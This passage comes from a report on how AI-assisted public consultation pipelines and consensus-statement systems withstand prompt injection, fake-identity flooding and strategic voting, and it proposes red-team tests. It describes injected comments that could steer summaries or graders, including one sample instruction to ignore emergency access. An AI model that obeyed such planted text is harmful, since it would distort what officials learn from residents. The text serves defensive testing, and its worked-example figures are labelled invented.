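| Honest comments that express the theme | Attacker adds up to 20 comments | Attacker replaces up to 20 comments |
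|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never reported | Never reported |
| 1 to 20 | Attacker can get it reported | Attacker can get it reported |
| 21 to 40 | Always reported | Attacker can remove it |
| 41 or more | Always reported | Always reported |

The threshold stops the attacker from getting a theme reported that no honest person expressed, but not from promoting a rare one. If one resident believes the rumour that the city will start charging for parking, 20 fake comments are enough to get it reported. A threshold of *k* + *r* guarantees that at least *r* honest people expressed each reported theme, so with *k* = 20, a city that wants at least ten needs a threshold of 30.

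Even without an attack, every theme in the second row disappears, including one that 20 real people raised. The same happens to a warning from the one resident who knows that the street is the only ambulance route to a care home. CAT's search for rare "golden insights" instead aims to keep points that few people raise. No threshold can keep a lone expert's honest point and also remove a lone liar's false one, because both have a count of one.

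A threshold of *k* excludes views held by fewer than *k* people, whatever the size of the consultation. A threshold of 21 therefore excludes views held by up to 2% of 1,000 people, but only 0.04% of 50,000. Raising *k* soon excludes more widely shared views. Protecting against the 201 fake comments in the earlier flooding example would need a threshold of 202, which would remove the concern about bus stops that 60 of the 1,000 honest residents shared.

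A city can reduce the loss by publishing one list of the themes above the threshold, with their counts, and a second list of rare points, labelled as rare, for officials to check on their merits. An attacker could put false claims on the second list but could not make them look widely held. With a limit of five points per comment, 20 hostile comments could add at most 100 entries for officials to read.

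### Where the guarantee ends

A bound on the counts does not cover text that a model writes afterwards. If the writing model receives only the counts and the approved names of themes, no contributor's wording reaches it, though it may still describe 51% as "overwhelming support". If it also receives quotations, an injection in one of them can influence the whole text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow a model to perform the final step only if the earlier outputs cannot carry instructions, for example because code has checked that each one is a number.

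RobustRAG's certificate for free text gives the worst possible score against a known correct answer, but a consultation has no correct summary to compare with. During a live consultation, a city can check the margin of a vote but cannot compute a comparable guarantee for the written summary.

The list of themes is also vulnerable. Consult and CAT both draw up their lists from batches of submissions, so a hostile text can affect which themes exist before counting begins. If the themes are badly chosen, the results will mislead even if the count is fully protected. Having the model extract topics from each submission separately moves the problem to the next step, because topics such as "lost trade" and "shops will close" must then be merged into one theme, and a model that merges all the topics reads them together. The city could instead have officials write the list, or generate it from submissions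 by people whose identity it has checked. A "none of these" label would show how many comments the list fails to cover, and officials could read those comments.

Finally, the bound does not apply if an attacker has more than *k* submissions, and the city cannot tell from the texts how many the attacker has. It has to choose *k* based on how hard it is to take part under several names. It can also publish the margin and the number of false submissions that would have changed the result, so that readers can judge whether an attack of that size is plausible.

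## Guarantees from voting rules and robust averages

Reading each submission separately gives an operator one entry per person, and a rule must then combine the entries. Some rules limit how far a minority of false entries can move the result. An operator can prove these limits for scores and votes, but for written statements they also depend on how well a model predicts what people would endorse. In both cases the limits are based on the number of participants, so they weaken when one person takes part under many names.

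### How many false scores an average can survive

Suppose the city asks five residents how many parking spaces it should keep near the shopping street. The table shows what happens when some of them give an absurd answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 6,000 | 1,228 | 40 |
| 20, 30, 40, 6,000, 6,000 | 2,418 | 40 |
| 20, 30, 6,000, 6,000, 6,000 | 3,610 | 6,000 |

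The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of scores that someone must replace to move the result as far as they like. With five scores, it is one in five for the mean and three in five for the median. With many scores, it is close to zero for the mean and about half for the median.

False answers can still move the median before it breaks down. If the two false answers replace 20 and 30, the median rises from 40 to 60, although it cannot leave the range of the honest answers. The mean is also safer than it appears in the table if the form limits what people can enter. With answers from 0 to 100, one person in 1,000 can move the mean by at most 0.1. For yes-or-no opinions, the median is the majority's side, so the number of false answers needed to change it depends on the margin of the vote.

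### Panels of AI judges

*RoPoLL* applies robust averages to panels of AI models that grade texts. Each judge gives several scores, for instance for accuracy and clarity, which together form a point in a space with one dimension per score. RoPoLL replaces the usual mean of the judges' points with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Taking a separate median for each score would ignore unusual combinations. If the honest judges give about 2.5 on both scales and a faulty one gives 0 and 5, each of its scores is possible on its own, but the pair is far from everyone else's.

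The researchers collected grades from 13 open models and corrupted some of the grades. In one test, they replaced 30% of the grades with random mixtures of the highest and lowest marks. A panel of three small models then had a typical error of 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median, on a scale from 0 to 4. A single model 18 times the size of the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. In the most extreme result, the mean's error was over 500 times larger, but only with grades so far outside the scale that a line of code could reject them.

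A panel of three can tolerate only one faulty judge. If each judge's grades independently have a 30% chance of being corrupted, at least two judges' grades will be corrupted in about 22% of cases.

### When people do the scoring

RoPoLL assumes that a text has a true score and that honest judges' scores scatter around it, but residents' wishes have no such true value. If 60 of 100 residents want no parking spaces and the other 40 want 50 spaces, the mean is 20 and the median is zero. The median would still be zero if those 40 wanted five spaces or 500. This insensitivity protects a panel from faulty judges, but here it hides what a large minority wants, so a city that uses a median should also publish the spread of answers.

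People may also answer strategically. They have no reason to if an odd number of them answer on a single scale and the result is the median. For example, if a resident wants 30 spaces and the median is 40, answering zero changes nothing, and answering more than 40 can only raise the median. With an even number of participants, a strategic answer can help. If two residents want 20 and 40 spaces and the city takes the midpoint, the first can get exactly 20 by answering zero.

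This protection weakens when people answer several questions at once. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, compare the geometric median to a tug-of-war in which everyone pulls with the same force, however far away they stand. A voter therefore gains nothing by moving their answer directly away from the result, which *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) also derives. But a voter can gain by pulling in a different direction. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simplest example, a false answer brings the result about 13% closer to what the voter wants, and they prove that the relative gain has no upper limit in specially arranged cases.

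A minority still cannot take full control of the geometric median, and in a large group with varied views there is usually a limit to how much a strategic voter can gain. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues also see a risk of escalation. Strategic voters do best by stressing the question that divides the group most. Their answers make the group look even more divided on that question, which gives others more reason to do the same. Eventually, the other questions might have little effect on the result.

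### Capping each participant's effect

If a consultation invites people to rate one another's proposals, most proposals will get only a few ratings. An attacker who is the only person to rate a proposal controls both its mean and its median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) instead requires that removing any one voter changes each score by at most a chosen amount *L*, so *F* attackers can move a score by at most *F* × *L*.

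One of their rules picks the score *z* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*z*² / (2*L*) + |*z* − *s*₁| + |*z* − *s*₂| + … + |*z* − *s*ₙ|

Without the first term, the result would be the ordinary median of the ratings *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and the pull gets stronger as the result moves further from zero. If *L* is 0.1 and three attackers give 100 points to a proposal that nobody else has rated, the median is 100, but this rule gives 0.3.

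The cap also limits the influence of honest voters. If 20 people give a proposal 5 points, its score is only 2, and it takes 50 such people to reach 5. Allouah and colleagues build this rule into a longer method that also puts harsh and generous raters on a common scale. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, a cap of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers and made the method much more accurate when there were. The method provably recovers a view that all voters share once enough of them take part. The researchers suspect that no capped rule can do the same for a view that only a majority shares.

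The cap applies to each account, so a person with 100 accounts gets 100 × *L*. *Solidago* (2022) describes the scoring system of the rating platform Tournesol, which therefore includes a measure of trust in each user. Users gain trust if their email address comes from an organisation that controls who gets one, such as the World Health Organization. Users with an address from a free provider can instead gain trust when other users vouch for them.

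### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

A consensus statement has no obvious mean or median. The Habermas Machine gets round this with its simulated election. Tessler and colleagues set out the full procedure:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion. The software turns the predictions into one ranking per participant.
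4. A simulated election combines the rankings and selects the best candidates.
5. The participants rank the selected statements themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates and runs another simulated election. The participants rank the revised statements and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Sometimes no candidate meets this condition, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method then compares chains of such majorities and judges each chain by the smallest majority in it.

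Tests with parts of the system removed showed that steps 3 and 4 contributed most to the groups' approval of the statements. But as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the system infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them.

### Where an attacker can enter

In step 2, the same model reads all the opinions, so a single opinion can influence every candidate statement. If all 32 candidates are slanted toward the attacker's view, even the fairest election can only choose among them. The injection experiments on British opinions tested a similar step but held no election afterward, so they do not show whether participants' rankings would have rejected the manipulated statements.

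In the prediction step, the model ranks the candidates for one participant at a time, so a hostile opinion should directly affect only its own author's ranking. But the same candidates appear in everyone's predictions, so an injected phrase that survives into a candidate could raise that candidate's predicted score for the whole group. The original reward model was a small model trained to predict ratings, and it predicted them better than a large general-purpose model did. An operator who used a chatbot for this step would probably lose accuracy, and would also be using a model built to follow instructions.

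Ordinary prediction errors can decide close elections too. If three of five people prefer statement A to statement B and the model gets one of the three wrong, B wins the comparison.

The critiques give a strategic participant a second chance to influence the text, at the stage where the system already gave minority views too much weight. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests that critiques could also help, since other participants can challenge a manipulated statement. It says that the system's robustness has not been fully tested and that its safeguards against coordinated false input are limited. The human rankings are the strongest check because people can reject a bad statement, but only if a better one is available and most voters are genuine.

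To handle 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 tables of ten. The system would merge the tables' statements in groups of ten, then merge the results. People could inspect the intermediate statements, but fewer attackers might be needed to control the outcome. If a majority decides at every level, attackers need only six people at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 in total. Random seating largely prevents this, because 216 attackers placed at random would have a majority at only about one table in 100.

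### A share of the statements for each group

A single statement may please nobody in a divided city. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead produce several statements, which may contradict one another, and aim to give each group its fair share of them. Their pilot condensed the opinions of 100 people into five statements.

The method uses a language model to write a statement that a given set of people would like and to predict how much a given person would like a given statement. It finds a statement with enough support, assigns it to a fixed number of its supporters, sets those people aside, and repeats the search with the remaining people.

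With 1,000 people and five statements, each statement represents 200 people. If any 200 people would all give some possible statement at least a certain rating, the process guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate that highly. The guarantee applies to all statements that anyone could write, so an organiser cannot evade it by leaving a good one off the list. If the 200 people have identical views, they are certain to get a statement they like. If their views differ, the guarantee is weaker, because only one of them has to get a good enough statement.

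Suppose the 1,000 real residents form five equal camps, so each camp of 200 is guaranteed one of the five statements. An attacker then adds 250 false identities who all express the same view. There are now 1,250 apparent people and each statement represents 250 of them, so the false group is guaranteed one statement. The real camps are each too small to be guaranteed one, and the five of them have to share the other four statements.

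With *h* honest people and *k* statements, an attacker needs at least *h* / (*k* − 1) false identities to be entitled to a statement.

| Statements on the slate | Real people owed one statement, if there are 1,000 and no attack | False identities owed one when added to 1,000 real people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 112 |
| 20 | 50 | 53 |

A longer slate represents smaller groups, so a smaller false group can also get a place on it. A false group may do better than a real group of the same size, because real people rarely agree so completely. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the identity checks used to count people.

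### When the model's answers are wrong

The original proof assumes that the language model performs both tasks perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, allow for four kinds of error:

- **β** is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- **γ** is the share of the possible supporters that the model's statement attracts.
- **δ** is how far the supporters' rating of that statement may fall short of the target.
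- **μ** is the share of the permitted length that the model effectively uses, because models often write less than they may.

With these errors, a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large to be guaranteed a statement, and the statement may be worth up to 2β + δ fewer points to its members. If γ and μ are both 0.8, a group needs 313 people instead of 200. If β and δ are both 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, the statement may be worth up to three points less. The paper also proves that no other method that relies on equally inaccurate answers can improve on the loss of 2β + δ.

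The proof covers both deliberate and accidental errors, but only if every answer stays within the limits. A single injection that turns a predicted rating of 1 into a 6 raises β to 5, which makes the guarantee vacuous. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o, the model they used, does not guarantee such limits, and they warn that prompt injections could manipulate the process.

Their tests show that errors matter even without an attack. They ran the system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. A separate GPT-4o prompt then estimated how much each person would like the statement assigned to them. The average estimates were between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. But of 100 alternative statements sampled for each set, between 5% and 19% revealed a group that had received less than it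 was entitled to, compared with 13% to 68% for the simpler methods. Estimates from the system's own GPT-4o prompt and the separate one agreed only weakly, and no real participant rated the results.

This version also divides up words instead of whole statements, so that a tenth of the people control a tenth of the text. For the drug reviews, the 160-word limit gave each person two words, and a false identity would have gained about the same.

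### Choosing a statement word by word

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that both earlier approaches let a model write the candidate statements before any fairness rule applies. They represent each participant by a language model with that person's opinion in its prompt. As the statement is generated, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they use this probability to measure how much the participant would like that token.

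One version draws the statement from a lottery. No group can use its proportional share of the probability to get a lottery that is better for some of its members and worse for none. The researchers checked this on a simulated example with only 81 possible statements. A second version searches for the single statement that is best for the least satisfied participant, and its worst-case results were better than the Habermas Machine's.

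The second version is a poor fit for open consultations because a statement's score depends only on its least satisfied reader. One person who rejects nearly everything can therefore steer the search, however many others take part. The lottery limits each group to its share, but a group can use false identities to increase that share. Both versions also assume that a model prompted with someone's opinion represents that person faithfully.

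### Why honesty is not always the best strategy

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule that meets four conditions has some situation in which a voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. The conditions are that at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, the rule involves no chance, and no single voter always decides the result.

For example, suppose five residents rank four statements under the Borda count, which gives 3 points to each resident's favourite, then 2, 1 and 0 to the rest. Three residents rank them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, so A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of B's supporters submits B, C, D, A instead, A drops to 11 points and B wins with 12, although three of the five residents prefer A.

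In the Habermas Machine, a participant writes an opinion, and a model predicts their ranking from it. A supporter of B would have to attack A's position strongly enough that the model predicts they would rank A last. This is harder to control than submitting a ranking directly, but a participant could practise on a copy of the system.

The theorem does not establish how often such situations arise or how easy they are to spot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which more than 100,000 neural networks learned to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place rankings, was harder.

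An operator can also avoid the theorem's conditions. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true of taking the median when positions lie on a single scale and everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal, because this rules out many of the rankings the theorem allows. Open-ended statements rarely fit on one scale, so in most consultations the operator cannot rely on the rule alone to keep people honest.

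### Do aggregators reward extreme proposals?

*How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that summaries shown during a debate may encourage people to exaggerate. In its example, 27 people name their preferred room temperature. Nine choose temperatures from 11 to 19 °C, nine from 21 to 29 °C, and nine from 31 to 39 °C. The system summarises these preferences as three temperatures, 15, 25 and 35 °C, which minimise the sum of the squared distances between each person's preference and the nearest of the three.

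A person who wants 32 °C now claims to want 55 °C. That answer is so far from the others that it gets its own representative, which leaves two for everyone else. The summary becomes 17.9, 32.8 and 55 °C, so the middle position is only 0.8 °C from what this person really wants. The arithmetic is correct, and a claim of 54 °C would indeed not have worked.

Their abstract lists the median among its examples, but they explain in the article that on a single scale the median gives people no reason to exaggerate. Behrens and colleagues also recommend plain distances instead of squared ones for choosing several representatives. With plain distances, the claim of 55 °C gives 15, 25 and 36 °C, which doesn't help the person who made it. However, that person could still succeed by exaggerating more. A claim of 79 °C would get its own representative, and the middle one would move to about 33 °C.

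Limiting the range of answers works better here. If the form accepts only 10 to 40 °C, no answer is far enough away to get its own representative. Publishing how many people each representative stands for also helps. In the manipulated summary, those numbers would be 14, 12 and 1. A proportional slate has similar protection built in, since each of three statements would have to represent nine people.

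The article presents its claim about real debates as a hypothesis and reports no experiment with people or language models. A model that summarises opinions may give a striking outlier its own paragraph, which would create the same incentive, even though the model does not minimise squared distances.

### Copies of statements and copies of people

A participant who can propose options may try to change the result by adding near-copies of one. Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Suppose 60 of 100 residents favour a weekend street closure, 40 oppose any closure, and each resident votes for one option. If the ballot contains two versions of the weekend closure, the 60 may split evenly between them, and the opponents would then win with 40 votes.

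Under the Borda count, clones can help their own side. If three residents prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins. If B's supporters add a copy that everyone ranks just below B, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) calls a rule independent of clones if adding or removing a clone does not change any other option's chance of winning. Simple voting and the Borda count fail this test. The Schulze method passes it, and A would still win in this example because three of the five residents prefer A to both versions of B.

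But language models tend to produce paraphrases, which voters may not rank exactly side by side. A majority might prefer A to one wording of B, while another majority prefers a slightly different wording of B to A. The winner then depends on which wordings are on the ballot. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that no rule can fully resist such near-clones if it follows the majority when there are only two options.

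This matters for systems like the one in *Habermolt* (2026), where AI agents represent participants and may add their own candidate statements. That system's elections use the Schulze method, which protects against exact clones, but an agent that adds many slightly different versions of a statement has more chances to find one that wins. In generative social choice, adding copies of a statement gives no advantage, because the guarantee already covers every possible statement and support comes from people.

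It is harder to guard against one person voting under several names. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if voters may hold any preferences, no rule can meet three conditions at once: nobody gains by voting under several names, nobody does worse by voting than by abstaining, and the rule treats all options alike.

One response is to favour the status quo instead of treating the options equally. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes rules that do this by requiring more than a simple majority for change. If 250 of 1,250 voters may be false, the city could close the street only with more than 750 votes in favour. Even if all the false voters supported the closure, it would still need the support of more than 500 of the 1,000 real voters. But if all the false voters opposed it, it would need the support of more than three quarters of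 the real voters. Once false voters make up a third of the total, they can block any change, even if every real voter wants it.

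## How to test an aggregation pipeline

The British government's tools Consult and CAT label honest submissions about as consistently as people do, but neither has a published test against hostile ones. An operator has to attack a copy of the pipeline to find out how much an attacker could change the output. The operator also needs a baseline from runs without an attack, because even then a model's output varies from run to run and leaves out minority views.

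### What F1 measures

The published evaluations of both tools mainly use the F1 score to compare the themes a tool assigns to a response with those a person assigns. The F1 score combines precision, which is the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose, with recall, which is the share of the person's themes that the tool found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns "lost trade" and "parking" to a response and the tool assigns only "lost trade", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators calculate this for each response and average the results.

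*Consult Evaluation* covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. A single reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%.

This comparison favours Consult because reviewers edited its themes instead of starting from scratch. Two people who separately edit the same draft usually differ more from each other than from the draft. If each changes the themes for a random 20% of responses, each matches the draft on 80%, but only 64% of responses keep the draft's themes in both versions. The revised list of themes may also have raised the later score.

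The Department for Transport tested CAT against labels that people had assigned without seeing its answers, and against labels that people had made by editing its answers. CAT scored 0.75 on 11 questions in the first test and 0.93 on seven questions in the second. The two tests used different questions, so the influence of CAT's answers may explain only part of the gap. When generating themes, CAT found 75% of those that people had listed independently, and 90% of those on lists that people had made by editing its own.

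An earlier test of Consult gave a less favourable result. DSIT's May 2025 transparency record, *Consult*, reports that two policy advisers and the tool each labelled 200 responses to three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. The tool agreed with the senior adviser on 62% of themes, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers.

### Why a good score does not rule out an attack

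An average over thousands of responses can hide a successful injection. Suppose a hostile text ruins the labels of all 20 responses in one of Consult's mapping prompts. In a check of 5,000 responses, that would lower an average F1 of 0.816 by about 0.003.

A flood might not lower the score at all, because the tool can label every false comment correctly.

F1 also doesn't detect themes missing from the list, because the tool and the reviewers choose from the same list. The Consult reviewers could tick "None of the above", and did so for 4.5% of responses. The evaluators conclude that the list missed no common theme. But that figure might not look high even if the list lacked a theme that 1% of people raised, which would be 50 people in a consultation with 5,000 responses.

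The evaluators also compared the rankings of themes before and after the reviewers' changes. Themes moved by half a place on average and never by more than three places. This suggests that ordinary errors have little effect on the rankings, but the comparison left out themes with less than 5% of responses, which an attacker would need the fewest submissions to affect.

Neither evaluation tested hostile input. DSIT's list of risks for Consult omits both prompt injection and coordinated submissions, and the September 2026 page on Consult, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, mentions neither. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* dates the CAT evaluation to December 2025. That evaluation gives no results from the Department for Transport's adversarial exercises.

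### What models lose without an attack

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that summaries under-represent minority positions and measured the size of the gap. The study trained a small model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion, then used that model to test 18 language models on ten questions with 300 opinions each.

Opinions that differed most from the rest scored 0.036 lower on average. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was 0.001. A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the original five-point scale, given how they converted the ratings. The gap was similar for all 18 models.

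In another test, 1,000 people answered each of two questions and said whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. The gap between self-described minority opinions and the rest reached 0.08, or about 0.6 of a point, for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for a question about how AI had changed people's lives.

Some of this gap may be legitimate, since a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will represent a minority opinion in less detail. The scoring model is also imperfect, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. But the gap is consistent across models, which suggests that an operator should expect any of them to lose some unusual views.

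The paper's abstract and introduction warn that models are sensitive to the order of the opinions, but the researchers found no consistent effect in the test reported in the appendix. They gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model 500 or 1,000 comments on two topics, and how well the summary represented a comment did not steadily rise or fall with its position. Ma, by contrast, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the first article in an experiment with news articles. Operators therefore have to measure the effect of order for their own model and task.

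An attack test is hard to interpret without a baseline failure rate from runs with no attack. Suppose a rare concern is missing from 30 of 100 summaries when the submissions include a hostile text. The attack had almost no effect if the concern is also missing from 28 of 100 summaries without the hostile text, but it caused nearly all the omissions if the concern is missing from only two.

### Preparing the test sets

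The operator needs sets of submissions with known right answers. Consult's developers made some by having a model invent people and write their responses, with the themes fixed in advance. Such responses are easy to produce, but the Department for Transport cites research in which models found themes much more reliably in synthetic responses than in human ones. The operator should therefore also use responses from old consultations, labelled by people who have not seen the tool's output.

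The operator should run tests on a copy of the pipeline, because texts planted in a live consultation could end up in the official record. The copy should use the same model, prompts, batch sizes and settings as the live pipeline. Before the first run, the operator should write down what results will count as failure, so that nobody is tempted to adjust the limits afterwards.

The table lists six tests in the order an operator should run them. The acceptable limits depend on what the output is for.

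| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same submissions again | Share of runs in which the majority, a main theme or the ranking changes | A clear majority changes, or a main theme disappears, more often than the limit |
| Replace one submission with an attack, and separately with a sincere opposing text | Error rate with the attack minus error rate with the sincere text | The difference, including its margin of error, exceeds the limit |
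| Plant a known rare view | Share of runs that report it accurately | The share is below the limit, or falls when a hostile text is present |
| Make 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the texts coordinated | Shift in the output compared with the shift in a correct count | The output shifts more than the count does |
| Remove submissions one at a time | Change in counts, themes and majority, beyond ordinary variation | One removal changes a count by more than one, or deletes a theme that others raised |
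| Let testers who know the defence attack it | Success rate of their best attack on new test sets | The rate, including its margin of error, exceeds the limit |

### Repeat runs and single replacements

The Department for Transport averaged its blind theme-generation results over five runs. Five runs are enough for an average but too few to find occasional failures reliably. If a main theme disappears in 10% of runs, the chance that it appears in every run is 59% with five runs and 4% with 30. Developers often fix the random settings to compare two versions of a tool, as the department did, but a test for occasional failures should use the live settings because it measures how much the live output varies.

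In the replacement test, the operator replaces the same submission in each version and changes nothing else. The sincere text should take the same side as the attack and be about the same length. The experiment by Gudiño and colleagues lacked this control. The operator recalculates the right answer after each replacement and counts errors rather than changes of direction.

The operator should test each of the attacker's possible aims, because a test that checks only for a change in the summary's direction would miss attacks that erase a theme or insert an advertisement. The operator should also try each attack at different points in the prompt. People or simple code should score at least a sample of the results, because an injection that survives into a summary might also mislead a model grading that summary.

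### Rare views and coordinated texts

For the rare-view test, the city could plant the warning about the ambulance route in one, three and then ten of 1,000 comments. A run would succeed only if the output gave the reason correctly and did not exaggerate how many people raised it. The city would then repeat the test with a hostile comment containing an instruction to ignore emergency access. If the output is meant to report only common themes, omitting the warning is not a failure, but the city needs another way to find such comments.

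CAT's published results don't show how often it misses rare themes. It found 90% of the rare themes on the final lists, but reviewers made those lists from CAT's own suggestions and a random sample of responses. If three of 5,000 people make a point, a sample of 120 has only a 7% chance of including it. If CAT missed the point too, it would not be on the list, so the miss would not count as an error.

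To test flooding, the city could start with a set of 600 comments in favour of the street closure and 400 against, then add coordinated comments against it until the added comments make up the required share of the total.

| Coordinated share of all comments | Comments added | Correct net position |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 53 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 111 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 250 | −0.04 |

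The city plots the pipeline's net position against the coordinated share and draws the correct values on the same graph. If the pipeline's line falls faster than the correct one, the pipeline exaggerates the effect of the coordinated submissions. If the two lines match, it counts accurately but has no protection against false identities. For a written summary without numbers, people who do not know the coordinated share can rate how strong the text makes support or opposition sound.

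The city should run this test with exact copies, with reworded versions, and with the same number of independently written comments that make the same argument. A system that groups campaign texts should group the copies but not the independent comments.

### Removing submissions and attacking the defence

Removing one submission at a time can reveal an influential text that nobody thought to look for. This test requires no planted text, so an operator can use it on a live consultation before publishing the results. If a pipeline labels each submission separately and counts the labels with ordinary code, removing one submission can change a theme's count by at most one. A larger change means the software has a bug or the labels vary between runs.

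For 1,000 comments, a full test takes 1,000 runs. The city could first remove blocks of 50, which takes 20 runs, and then test individual comments in the blocks that made a difference. Opposite effects within a block can cancel out, so this shortcut may miss some comments.

If the city flags every change outside the range that covers 95% of repeat runs, it will flag about 50 of 1,000 harmless comments by chance. It should rerun the pipeline several more times without each flagged comment before drawing a conclusion. The city should also try removing similar comments together, because if an attacker sent two copies, removing only one reveals little while the other still works.

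In the final and most demanding test, the testers receive the code, the prompts and a description of every defence, and can run the pipeline as often as their budget allows. After they choose their best attack, the operator measures its success rate on sets of submissions the testers have not used, because an attack chosen from hundreds of attempts may have done well partly by luck. The operator should also record how many attempts and hours the testers needed.

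### What no successes in 300 trials means

Suppose an attack fails in all 300 independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

An attack that fails in all 300 trials could still have a true success rate of about 1%. With no successes, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so an operator needs about 3,000 trials without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

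Trials are independent only if each one tells the operator something new. Running one attack 300 times on the same comments measures the risk for those comments and says little about others. Suppose the operator uses 30 sets of comments with ten runs each, and the correlation between results from the same set is 0.5. With *m* runs per set and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent trials is roughly:

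300 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The upper limit is then about 5% instead of 1%.

Even a 1% success rate matters if there are many attempts. If each of the Department for Transport's 55 or so consultations a year received one such attack, the chance of at least one success would be about 42%. The limit also applies only to the attacks in the test. The success rate could be much higher with a new wording, a different model or an attacker with more time, and no number of failed trials with old attacks can rule this out. A certified bound covers every possible text, but only for the property it describes and only under its assumptions.

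### A worked example

The results in this example are invented. A city prepares 300 different test sets of 100 comments, each with 60 in favour of the closure and 40 against. It tests two designs. The first summarises all 100 comments in a set with one prompt. The second labels each comment separately, counts the labels with code, and reports only themes that at least three comments mention.

The city decides in advance that the output may get the majority wrong in at most 5% of ordinary runs. Replacing a sincere comment with an injection may raise the error rate by at most two percentage points. A warning about the ambulance route, planted in one comment, must appear in at least 90% of outputs.

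| Test | One prompt | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same comments, no attack: wrong majority | 9 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Sincere opponent replaces one supporter: wrong majority | 12 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Injection replaces the same supporter: wrong majority | 48 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Ambulance warning in one comment: reported accurately | 246 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| 11 coordinated opponents added (10% of the total): wrong majority | 138 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
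| Best attack by informed testers: wrong majority | 261 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

After the replacement, 59 comments are still in favour and 41 against, so the right answer has not changed. With one prompt, the injection produced errors in 16% of sets and the sincere text produced errors in 4%, so the injection's own effect is about 12 percentage points.

To find the margin of error, the city looks at the sets where the two results differ. In *b* = 42 sets only the injection caused an error, and in *c* = 6 sets only the sincere text did. Another six sets went wrong both times. With *n* = 300, the standard error of the difference is:

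√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(48 − 36²/300) / 300 ≈ 0.022

The 95% confidence interval is about 12 ± 4 points, or 8 to 16, so the first design clearly fails.

The design with separate labels passes the majority tests, as the bound predicts, because one replacement cannot reverse a lead of 20. But it never reports the ambulance warning, because only one comment contains it and the threshold is three. The first design did better on this test, although its 82% was also below the limit.

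The city adds a separate list of rare points and repeats the test. The warning now appears in 288 of 300 outputs, or 96%. But in 270 of 300 sets, the informed testers also get the false claim that the council has already cancelled the closure onto the list. The city decides to publish the counts and have officials check every rare point before publishing it.

It also increases the coordinated share to 20%, which adds 25 opponents to each set. Both designs now usually report a majority against the closure. The second design's majority is a correct count of the texts, 65 to 60, so better labelling cannot fix it. The city needs to group the campaign texts or check who sent them.

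### What a human reviewer can catch

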